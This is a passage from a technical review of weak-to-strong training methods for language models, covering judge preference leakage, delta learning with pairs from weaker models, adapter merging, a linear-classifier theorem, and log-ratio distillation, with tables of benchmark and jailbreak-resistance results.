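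The students inherited mostly superficial features. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues then had another model remove particular features from the answers while preserving their meaning. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, neutralizing style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing format lowered it to 9.8%. For the students of Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Smaller students generally had higher scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur in every answer, such as formatting, which fits the idea that a student inherits whatever is easiest to learn.

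These results affect any comparison between teachers, because if GPT-4o writes one student's training data and also scores the students, its student may win without being better. Mathematical questions are a safer basis for comparison. They showed the least leakage, presumably because their answers depend little on taste. For open-ended questions, Li and colleagues tested several corrections on pairs of answers that people had already judged. The bias towards answers from GPT-4's students was 17.8 points without correction and 18.3 with a prompt intended to reduce it. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

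## Can answers from two weak models improve a stronger one?

Preference training doesn't require the student to copy either of the answers it compares, so both could come from weaker models. Geng and colleagues call this delta learning, after the difference ("delta") in quality between the answers. They tested it on real chat data, in two controlled experiments and in a full training recipe.

Geng and colleagues began with UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which many models answered the same prompts and GPT-4 scored the answers. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, which rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They removed answers from every model rated about as high as Llama-3.2-3B or higher, then trained two Llama students on the rest. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

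| Student | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT made both students worse, and the stronger one declined more, as one would expect if it was copying weaker models. DPO improved both slightly. But GPT-4 had picked the better answer in each pair, so the students may have learned from GPT-4's choices as well as from the weak models' answers.

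### Bold headings and the student's own answers

In the next experiment, Geng and colleagues defined a better answer as one with more bold headings, so they needed no judge. When a prompt asked for bolded sections, Llama-3.2-3B used 5.9 headings on average. The researchers had the same model write answers with an exact number of headings and trained copies of it on about 16,000 examples.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
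|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the student's heading count towards three, but DPO on the same kind of answer raised it to 81. In the controls, shown in the last two rows, reversing the labels nearly eliminated the headings, and training on pairs with no difference changed almost nothing, so DPO does not add headings by itself.

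Nobody would want an answer with 81 headings. In the example that Geng and colleagues print, the trained student put nearly every word in bold. The pairs taught it that more headings are better, but not when to stop. Like DPO, SFT can take a student past its training data. A student trained with SFT on answers with nine headings reached 24.6.

Headings are much easier to learn than general quality, so the third experiment used ordinary answers. The student, Llama-3.1-8B, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B answered the same 50,000 prompts. The student was then trained with DPO to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's. The chosen answers were therefore no better than what the student already wrote, and some of the rejected answers were probably better than the chosen ones.

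| Training | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on the student's own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's answers over own | 63.2 |

A gain of 0.4 points is too small to mean much by itself. Scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks, mostly by less than a point, and fell by 1.3 points on the eighth, reasoning puzzles. The comparison with reversed labels is more convincing, because reversing the labels on the same texts turned the small gain into a loss of 0.7 points. The gain probably came from eliciting abilities the student already had, since the chosen answers contained nothing it couldn't already write.

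The effect was also much smaller than DPO could produce in theory. These two Llama models solve 83.7% and 75.7% of the GSM8K problems. If we count answers only as right or wrong and set $\beta = 1$, as in the earlier calculation, training the student to prefer the first model's answers to the second's should raise its accuracy from 83.7% to about 89%, but it reached only 84.2%.

### Replacing GPT-4o in the Tülu 3 recipe

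Geng and colleagues then tried delta learning in a realistic setting, the preference training of Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They kept the original recipe's prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, but replaced its large generators and GPT-4o judge with two small models. This avoided about $10,000 in judging costs, and writing the chosen answers with a 3B model took about 6% of the original computation. The new chosen answers were worse, averaging 3.98 out of 5 when scored by GPT-4o, compared with 4.44 for the originals.

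The table shows the results. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark where a language model judges the answers.

| Preference pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's average, 11 benchmarks | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 15.8 |
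| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| Original pairs, judged by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 32.8 |

All three weak datasets improved the student. The Llama pair raised the student's arithmetic score from 76.0% to 81.5%, although both Llama models solve fewer problems than the student did before training. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the score.

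The Qwen 1.5B pair is the example from the first section, in which answers from a teacher that scores 66% are chosen over answers from one that scores 39%. The student reached 79.8%, so it did more than imitate its teachers, but it fell about 11 points short of the idealized 91%.

Qwen 3B, the teacher that gave the best result, scored slightly higher than the student on average and beat it on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On MATH it scored 63.1%, about twice the student's 31.2%. The student could therefore have learned some mathematics from the chosen answers themselves, so the 63.4 is not a pure case of learning from weaker models.

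Qwen 1.5B is a fairer test. It scored below the student on nine benchmarks, yet the student improved on eight of them and gained an average of 1.7 points across the nine. But almost 40% of the student's total gain came from MATH, where Qwen 1.5B scored ten points higher than the student.

The Qwen 3B result is best read as a tie with the original data. Its 0.4-point lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, and both students average 66.1 on the other ten benchmarks. Geng and colleagues trained their best configuration with five random seeds and reported the best run. The Tülu 3 developers had also chosen among seeds, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a difference this small could easily be luck.

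### Does model size work as a judge?

The recipe assumes that the larger model's answer is better. To test this, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, and it agreed with the size-based labels 80.5% of the time. A student trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for one trained on the size-based labels.

GPT-4o's judgement therefore added nothing on average, which answers the objection to the UltraFeedback experiment. It did change scores on individual benchmarks. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose to 62.4 with GPT-4o's labels and to 57.7 with the size labels. The AlpacaEval 2 score was lower with GPT-4o's labels, probably because GPT-4o tends to pick longer answers. The student trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer, and the benchmark corrects for length.

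Geng and colleagues also read some of the pairs to see how the answers differed. In one, a girl brings 30 cupcakes to a class of 27 pupils and two adults, and three pupils are absent. The 3B model subtracts 26 cupcakes and gets 4 left over. The 1.5B model leaves out the adults, subtracts 24 and gets 6. In other pairs, the larger model gave more detail or added reasons to a one-word answer. Geng and colleagues found no single way in which the larger model's answers were always better.

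The chosen answers were shorter on average in all three datasets, so the student did not simply learn to write longer ones. When Qwen 1.5B's answers were chosen over Qwen 0.5B's, the chosen answers averaged 777 tokens and the rejected ones 1,318. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Some pairs may therefore teach the student little beyond avoiding endless repetition, which it hardly needs to learn.

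The recipe also worked on another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original OLMo 2 preference data. Replacing DPO with SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference model, brought the Tülu student to 62.4. Geng and colleagues also proved that, in a simple linear model, a gap between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student.

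### Weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Preference training on the weak pairs made the Tülu student less safe. It still refused about 96% of openly harmful requests, but it became less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Preference pairs | Model that wrote the chosen answers | Model that wrote the rejected answers | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
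| None | – | – | 90.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Original pairs, judged by GPT-4o | – | – | 79.1 |

The best pair for general ability did the most damage to safety. Geng and colleagues suggest that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the pair trained the student in the wrong direction on safety. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Llama model resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one, and the student trained on that pair still lost eight points. The student trained on the original data lost 11 points, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be partly responsible, as Geng and colleagues also suggest.

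A developer who labels answers by model size assumes that the larger model is better at everything the student will learn from it. Comparing the two models on safety first would be sensible.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning to train Olmo 3, whose "Think" versions write out long reasoning before they answer. Few open models did this, so it was hard to collect answers from many models and have a judge compare them. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers instead used Qwen3 32B to write the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B to write the rejected ones, for 200,000 prompts. Geng and Ivison also worked on Olmo 3, so this is not an independent replication.

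The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter student. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Student before this stage | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
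| Student after SFT on chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Student after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

SFT lowered the student's score on all ten benchmarks, while DPO raised it on seven. But the teacher, Qwen3 32B, was stronger than the student, beating it on all ten benchmarks by an average of 13 points. The experiment therefore shows that training on comparisons between answers can improve a model even when training it to imitate answers makes it worse, but it can't show that two weak models are enough to improve a stronger one.

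Imitating a much better model surprisingly hurt the student. The developers think the student had little left to learn from such answers, because it had already trained on 2.3 million examples with reasoning from models such as DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. That may explain a lack of improvement better than a loss of six points. The earlier data was also a carefully tested mixture, and the developers had checked many of its answers for correctness. They describe no such check for the new chosen answers, so further SFT on them may have undone some of the benefit of the earlier data.

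*Olmo 3* also reports that DPO improved pass@k on AIME, which, by the test in the first section, is evidence of new ability and not only elicitation. New ability is more plausible here than in the experiments with small teachers because the chosen answers came from a model that can solve problems the student can't.

After DPO, the developers used reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards for answers that a program can check. To see whether DPO still mattered, they ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with and without the DPO stage before it.

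| Training | Average before reinforcement learning | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

Most of the advantage from DPO remained after reinforcement learning, falling from 2.6 to 2.2 points. Reinforcement learning also reversed the loss in instruction following, raising the DPO student's IFEval score from 75.9 to 82.3. These results come from single runs, and a third of the remaining advantage comes from one set of science questions, GPQA. The safety results were better than for Tülu. DPO raised the safety score of the final 7B Think model from 65.8 to 67.7.

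### Combining several weak pairs

In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether several weak pairs from different model families help more than one. Their main student was Qwen3-8B. Three pairs of models answered about 7,500 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and four pairs answered up to 8,000 questions that required searching Wikipedia in several steps. Each of these models scored below Qwen3-8B on the benchmarks that Sun and colleagues list for both it and Qwen3-8B, so this is a clearer test of weak teachers than Olmo 3 or the best Tülu result.

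They trained a separate adapter on each pair. An adapter is a small addition to a model's parameters. If $W$ is one of the student's matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, training leaves it alone and learns a change that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

For a 4,096 by 12,288 matrix with $r = 64$, this means learning about one million numbers instead of 50 million. All the adapters start from the same student, so Sun and colleagues can merge them into one after training.

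The simplest way to merge the adapters is to average their weight changes $\Delta W$. Sun and colleagues instead split each change into three factors, $\Delta W = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $S$ contains their strengths. They average each factor across the adapters and multiply the averages.

The method has to align the adapters' directions before averaging them. Suppose two adapters each change a single weight by 3, but one stores this as $1 \times 3 \times 1$ and the other as $-1 \times 3 \times -1$. Averaging the factors gives $0 \times 3 \times 0 = 0$, so the changes cancel out even though they are identical. Flipping the signs of the second adapter's two $-1$ factors first gives the correct change of 3. With full matrices, the method rotates each adapter's directions to match those of a reference adapter.

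The table shows average scores on four reasoning benchmarks and seven search benchmarks. The search scores are F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Weakest single pair (Llama 3.2 3B over 1B) | 73.3 | 50.9 |
| Best single pair | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| All pairs together in one run | 74.9 | 52.8 |
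| Two pairs, one after the other | 71.0 | 47.9 |
| Separate adapters, simple average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| Separate adapters, aligned before averaging | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Each pair helped when used alone, although the Llama pair barely affected search. Training on all the pairs in one run worked less well than training on the best pair alone, and training on two pairs one after the other left the student worse than it was at the start. Merging separately trained adapters gave the best results. On search, merging used the same pairs as the combined run and about the same number of training steps, but trained four times as many parameters.

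For search, a simple average of the adapters gives most of the improvement, so the exact merging method matters less than training the adapters separately. For reasoning, a simple average (76.5) is worse than the best single pair (77.2). Two existing merging methods without the alignment step do slightly better than that pair (77.5 and 77.7), so alignment is not essential for beating it, but alignment gives the largest gain. Sun and colleagues have no theory that predicts which adapters will combine well.

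They also merged every possible subset of the adapters. Each merged model beat all the smaller combinations it contained, but adding pairs did not fully make up for weak ones. The two weakest reasoning pairs together scored 76.1, while the best pair alone scored 77.2.

### What the pairs taught the student

The adapters seem to combine because they teach the student different behaviors. Sun and colleagues had a larger Qwen model classify the student's behavior on 500 search questions, and they checked the results themselves.

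| Student | Checks information | Adapts its searches |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2% | 23.6% |
| Search-R1 7B over 3B | 5.3% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | 75.9% | 14.7% |
| Both adapters merged | 61.2% | 56.7% |

Search-R1, a family of models trained to use a search engine, provided the best single pair for search. The student trained on that pair learned to adapt its searches but almost stopped checking what it found. Its average score still rose, so a developer looking only at the score would not notice the change. The merged student resumed checking and kept much of the other improvement.

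Imitation also failed in the search experiments. SFT on the answers of Qwen3 4B lowered the score from 50.7 to 48.5, while preference training on the same model's pairs raised it from 50.7 to 52.9. Sun and colleagues used ORPO for this preference training because DPO had reduced the share of correctly formatted answers from 97% to 83% in early trials. ORPO combines the preference comparison with an SFT loss on the chosen answer. Some imitation apparently helped to preserve the format, even though imitation alone lowered the score.

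Some of the reasoning gain may come from the student finishing more of its answers. Sun and colleagues examined 60 GPQA errors by the student trained on the best single pair. In 35 of them, the student never finished or didn't give its answer in the required form. They describe the 60 as a random sample and report that the merged model got all of them right. It is very unlikely that both are true, because the merged model's accuracy on GPQA was only 2.3 points higher than that student's (48.8% versus 46.5%).

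The untrained student may also have been performing below its best. The student, Qwen3-8B, scores 81.5% on MATH in Sun and colleagues' evaluation, but 95.1% in *Olmo 3*, where it reasons at length and can use up to 32,768 tokens. The 7B DeepSeek-R1 model that wrote the chosen answers in the best reasoning pair scores 72.5% and 87.9%, so the teacher is weaker than the student in both evaluations. But a student that starts below its best has more ability left to elicit, so the gains might be smaller with longer answers.

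### Wrong labels and pairs that did not help

Like Geng and colleagues, Sun and colleagues labelled the larger model's answer as better without checking it. They then compared the answers with the official ones to see how often the labels were right. In all seven pairs of models, the chosen answers were correct more often than the rejected ones, by 14 to 16 percentage points on search and 6 to 8 on arithmetic.

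The check can test a label only when exactly one of the two answers is correct, which was true of 18% to 24% of the pairs. Among these pairs, the labels were right 85% to 89% of the time on search but only about 66% on arithmetic. For the DeepSeek-R1 models, the correct answer was therefore labeled as better than a wrong one in about 16% of all pairs, and the reverse happened in 8%. The student still gained more from this pair of models than from any other. As long as right labels outnumber wrong ones, their combined effect seems to improve the student.

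According to Sun and colleagues, both answers were wrong in most of the remaining pairs. This is hard to believe for arithmetic, because the larger DeepSeek-R1 model solves 83.6% of the GSM8K test problems. If the training problems are about as difficult, both models could be wrong on at most about 16% of them. The check may have failed to recognize many correct answers because of how the models wrote them, so the 66% figure is also uncertain.

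Two other pairs of models did not help. ZeroSearch is a family of models that learned to search using a language model in place of a search engine. Training the student to prefer the 7B ZeroSearch model's answers over the 3B model's lowered the student's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several searches to answer. A pair from SSRL, another method that trains models to search without a real search engine, had a similar result.

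Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models trained on simulated searches of different difficulty. If so, the models differ in more ways than ability, and the student would learn those other differences too. But the check of the labels did not include ZeroSearch, so its larger model may not have been much better on these questions. The loss could also be noise, since the merged model's score on MuSiQue varied by 3.3 points when Sun and colleagues retrained the four search adapters with other random seeds.

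## Why can the difference between two weak models point the right way?

Subtracting the weaker model from the stronger one removes what they have in common, including shared mistakes. If both write that 7 × 8 = 54, the mistake appears in both the chosen and rejected answers, so preference training provides no signal to make it more or less likely. What remains is partly the stronger model's extra ability and partly mistakes and habits that only one of them has. The student improves if the extra ability outweighs those mistakes and habits.

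Geng and colleagues worked out when this happens for a very simple kind of model, a linear classifier.

### The delta learning theorem

Every model in the theorem answers yes-or-no questions. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, a model $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights, and the model answers "yes" when the weighted sum of the inputs is positive. The correct answers come from an ideal model $\theta^*$ of the same kind. It helps to picture each model as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. The arrow's length has no effect on its answers, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the ideal arrow:

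$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{angle}}{180^\circ}$$

A model that points in the same direction as $\theta^*$ is always correct, and one perpendicular to it is correct half the time.

Two teachers label each input. The more accurate one, $\theta_c$, supplies the chosen label $y_c$, and the less accurate one, $\theta_r$, supplies the rejected label $y_r$. The student $\theta_0$ trains on a simplified preference loss, $-(\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x))$, which has no reference model. When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student doesn't change. When only $\theta_c$ says "yes", training adds a small multiple of $x$ to the student's weights, and when only $\theta_r$ says "yes", training subtracts it. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in this direction:

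$$\hat\theta_c - \hat\theta_r$$

The hats mean that both teachers' arrows are scaled to length 1, so only their directions matter.

Moving this way helps only if it turns the student towards $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the ideal model and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. Each arrow of length 1 then has a part along the truth, whose length is this cosine, and a part at a right angle to the truth, which is its error. With $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the three errors, the student starts to improve when

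$$\kappa = \underbrace{(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)}_{\text{useful signal}} - \underbrace{\alpha_0 \; e_0 \cdot (e_c - e_r)}_{\text{reinforced error}} > 0$$

The factor $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ measures how much better the chosen teacher is. The factor $1 - \alpha_0^2$ is the squared length of the student's error, so a student with a small error gains little from the same teachers. The product $e_0 \cdot (e_c - e_r)$ is positive when the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own error, and training then makes that error larger. The added error reduces the student's alignment in proportion to $\alpha_0$, so it has no effect on a student with no alignment.

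The teachers' abilities affect the useful signal only through the difference between them, so the condition does not require either teacher to be better than the student.

### An 80% student with 70% and 60% teachers

Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time. The angles to the truth are 36°, 54° and 72°, so the cosines are 0.809, 0.588 and 0.309. The useful signal is

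$$(0.588 - 0.309) \times (1 - 0.809^2) \approx 0.096$$

The student's error has length 0.588, and the teachers' errors have lengths 0.809 and 0.951. If the teachers' errors are independent of each other, they are nearly at right angles, and the difference between them has length $\sqrt{0.809^2 + 0.951^2} \approx 1.249$. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between this difference and the student's error. The harmful term is then

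$$0.809 \times 0.588 \times 1.249 \times \cos\varphi \approx 0.594 \cos\varphi$$

The harmful effect of the errors exceeds the useful signal when $\cos\varphi$ is above about 0.16, that is, when $\varphi$ is below about 81°. So even a slight resemblance between the student's error and the difference between the teachers' errors makes training harmful.

Random directions are rarely that similar in high dimensions. The typical cosine between two random errors is about $1/\sqrt{d-1}$, or 0.02 in 2,000 dimensions, far below the limit. In ten dimensions it is 0.33, and about a third of random teacher pairs would push the student the wrong way. Geng and colleagues state that at least 90% of pairs work above 2,000 dimensions. Their formula gives a cautious threshold of about 1,600. When calculated directly, the condition needs only about 65 dimensions to hold for 90% of pairs.

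The theorem guarantees an improvement, but in this example it is tiny. With unlimited data and all the errors at right angles, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. If training continues, the student eventually points along the difference and its accuracy falls to 57%, below both teachers. Geng and colleagues describe the peak as a "sweet spot" in training length. The gain is small because the signal is noisy. The teachers disagree on 44% of inputs, and the better teacher is right in only 61% of those cases.

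### When the models share mistakes

High dimension protects the student only from resemblances that occur by chance, and language models' mistakes aren't random. Goel and colleagues found that different models often give the same wrong answers.

Sharing can help or harm, depending on who shares with whom. Let $c_c$ be the cosine between the student's error and the better teacher's, and $c_r$ the cosine between the student's error and the worse teacher's. In the same example, training on the difference is harmful at the start when

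$$0.81\, c_c - 0.95\, c_r > 0.20$$

Training is never harmful if the student shares errors equally with both teachers. The worse teacher's error vector is longer, so subtracting it pushes the student away from the shared mistake. But if the student shares errors only with the better teacher, a cosine of 0.25 between their errors is enough to make training harmful.

The next table extends the example to four cases, with a cosine of 0.6 between any shared errors. It compares training on the difference with training only on the better teacher's labels. Both columns assume unlimited data and that training stops when the student is at its best.

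| Models that share errors | Best accuracy from the difference | Best accuracy from the better teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| All three | 80.9% | 80.0% (no gain) |
| Student and worse teacher | 82.9% | 81.8% |
| Student and better teacher | 80.0% (no gain) | 80.0% (no gain) |

When no errors are shared, briefly imitating a teacher weaker than the student works better than using the difference. The theorem therefore can't fully explain why, in the experiments of Geng and colleagues, SFT made students worse while preference training improved them. Shared errors are a more plausible reason, because in the second row imitation is harmful from the first step and the difference still helps.

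The gain is largest when the rejected model makes the student's own mistakes, only more strongly. A smaller model from the student's family is a natural candidate. The bottom row is the worrying case because Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so a capable student could share more errors with the chosen model than with the rejected one.

In this geometry, the less accurate model usually has more of the error the two models share, but language models may not follow that pattern on every question. A small model may answer at random where a larger one has learned a popular misconception. Training a model to prefer the larger model's answers would then teach it the misconception, and adding more pairs from the same two models wouldn't correct it.

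### The log-ratio as a reward

For language models, the counterpart of the difference between two arrows is the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose generator C writes every chosen answer and generator R every rejected one, with probabilities $p_c$ and $p_r$. Someone then sees two answers, $a$ and $b$, without the labels. The odds that C wrote $a$ and R wrote $b$, and not the other way round, are

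$$\frac{p_c(a)\, p_r(b)}{p_c(b)\, p_r(a)}$$

The logarithm of these odds is

$$\log\frac{p_c(a)}{p_r(a)} - \log\frac{p_c(b)}{p_r(b)}$$

DPO assumes that the log-odds of one answer beating another equal the difference between their rewards. The reward that best fits the labels is therefore $\log(p_c/p_r)$, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also notes. This reward depends only on how much more likely C is than R to write an answer, so a wrong answer that is twice as likely under C as under R gets the same reward as a right answer with that ratio.

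*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) proves the remaining step. At DPO's optimum, the student's odds between two answers equal the reference model's odds times the preference labels' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Inserting the odds above gives the formula from the first section, which multiplies the student's starting probabilities by $(p_c/p_r)^{1/\beta}$.

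*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation in reverse, to find the rejected model that would lead the student to a given target. It assumes that the chosen answers come from the reference model. Suppose answers are simply right or wrong, and the student is right half the time and the target 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal rejected model is right 20% of the time, so it is as far behind the student, in odds, as the student is behind the target. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is right 47% of the time, because the exponent multiplies the difference in log-odds by ten. In theory, then, a very small difference between the chosen and rejected models can improve the student a lot, but real training has to estimate the ratio from a limited number of answers.

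### Adding the difference to the student's own predictions

Yu and colleagues, whose *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* appeared in July 2026, avoid estimating the ratio from answers. They run the two weak models on the student's text and read off their scores for every possible next token. These scores, called logits, become probabilities through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to one. The method builds an artificial teacher:

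$$\pi_T = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

Here $z_{\text{base}}$ are the logits of a frozen copy of the student, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are those of the stronger and weaker small models, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so the artificial teacher gives each token a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}} (\pi^+/\pi^-)^\alpha$. This has the same form as the DPO optimum, with $\alpha$ in place of $1/\beta$.

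The following example uses $\alpha = 1$ and adds a second small model to the "7 × 8 =" example from the first section. Both small models are worse than the student.

| Next token | Student | Stronger small model | Weaker small model | Ratio | Student × ratio | Artificial teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.600 | 0.907 |
| 54 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.085 |
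| 63 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

Ordinary distillation from the stronger small model would lower the probability of "56" to 0.50, but the artificial teacher raises it to 0.91. Both small models assign the same probability to the wrong answer "54", so its ratio is 1, and its probability falls only because the probability of "56" rises.

The student then learns from the artificial teacher by on-policy distillation. At each position, this teacher is the best compromise between a high average log-ratio and closeness to the student's starting model, with $1/\alpha$ as the weight on closeness. The result still differs slightly from DPO's optimum, which applies the ratio to whole answers. The artificial teacher rescales its probabilities after every token, so a token's probability reflects its own ratio but not the ratios of the tokens that could follow it.

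### Results on mathematics and code

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps with its long-reasoning mode switched off. The table shows average scores on four sets of competition problems.

| Difference between | Stronger small model | Weaker small model | Student before | Student after direct distillation | Student after learning from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B | 14.9 | 1.7 | 17.0 | – | 23.0 |
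| Qwen3-4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 14.9 | 17.0 | 46.5 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9 without a hint | 14.9 without a hint | 17.0 | – | 18.4 |

The first row is the clearest test of weak teachers, because both models scored below the student and neither had extra training. The student still gained six points, though almost half of the gain came from one competition, HMMT in November 2025, where its score rose from 9.0 to 20.1. On code, the same pair raised the average only from 57.6 to 58.8. When Yu and colleagues replaced the 0.6B model with a 1.7B one, the mathematics score reached 21.7.

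The 4B expert in the second row is small but not weak. It scored almost three times as high as the student on these problems, so most of the student's gain is ordinary learning from a better model. Direct distillation alone produced 29.5 points of the 34.8-point gain. Using the difference added the other 5.3 and took the student past the expert. On code, using the difference also beat direct distillation, 60.9 to 58.7, but the student stayed below the expert's 61.5.

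The hints in the last row come from known solutions, so the student is not learning from the weak model alone. The gain is also small.

Yu and colleagues also took the 1% of tokens with the highest log-ratios, the ones the difference favors most, and used a classifier to label each token's role in the solution. Calculation accounts for 41% of all tokens, but only 28% of the most favored ones when the difference is between a larger and a smaller model. Tokens that analyze the problem or plan the solution were more common among the favored tokens than overall. That suggests elicitation, since a student that plans better can make more use of the mathematics it has already learned.

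The results also depend on $\alpha$. When it is small, the artificial teacher hardly differs from the student, and the student does worse than under direct distillation. When it is large, the teacher starts to produce text that the student would rarely write, and scores fall on most benchmarks.

### Learning from a teacher that remains weaker

The result with the 4B expert doesn't show whether the difference still helps when the specially trained small model remains worse than the student. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* with two models discussed earlier, R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had raised the small model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 28.5 to 51.3, but the student, R1-Distill-7B, already scored 56.7.

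Direct distillation from JustRL-1.5B lowered the student's score to about 50, close to its teacher's. Feng and colleagues instead rewarded each token according to how much more likely reinforcement learning had made it in the small model, $\log(\pi_{\text{after}}/\pi_{\text{before}})$, and penalized the student for moving away from its starting point. This raised the student's score to 63.1 and that of a stronger student, Qwen3-4B, from 72.5 to 77.6. On the 2025 problems, the two students improved by 8.3 and 3.2 points, respectively.

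Copying the small teacher therefore harmed the 7B student, but copying only what training had changed in the teacher helped. That change came from rewards given by a program that checks answers, not from weak supervision, and copying it gives the student some of the information in those rewards.

Feng and colleagues argue that the log-ratio recovers the reward that trained the small model. They treat the small model as the one that best balances earning a reward against staying near its starting point. But any two models fit this description for some reward, so the fit doesn't show that the reward is correctness rather than, for example, a preferred answer length. The ratio also doesn't show how strongly the small model's training held it near its starting point, so nobody can calculate the right penalty in advance. Feng and colleagues adjust it during training.

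### Using the difference to adjust the student's own learning

The methods of Yu and Feng both make the difference something for the student to aim at. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, published in September, give it a smaller role. Their student learns by reinforcement learning from a program that checks its answers. At each token, this produces a gradient $g$, the change in the student's logits that would raise the reward. The small model's change during its own reinforcement learning supplies a direction $u$ of length 1, and the method enlarges the part of the gradient that lies along it:

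$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(u \cdot g)\,u$$

If $g = (3, 4)$, $u = (1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the new gradient is (4.5, 4). When the checker's gradient is zero, the new gradient is also zero, so the small model can speed up learning but cannot determine where it converges.

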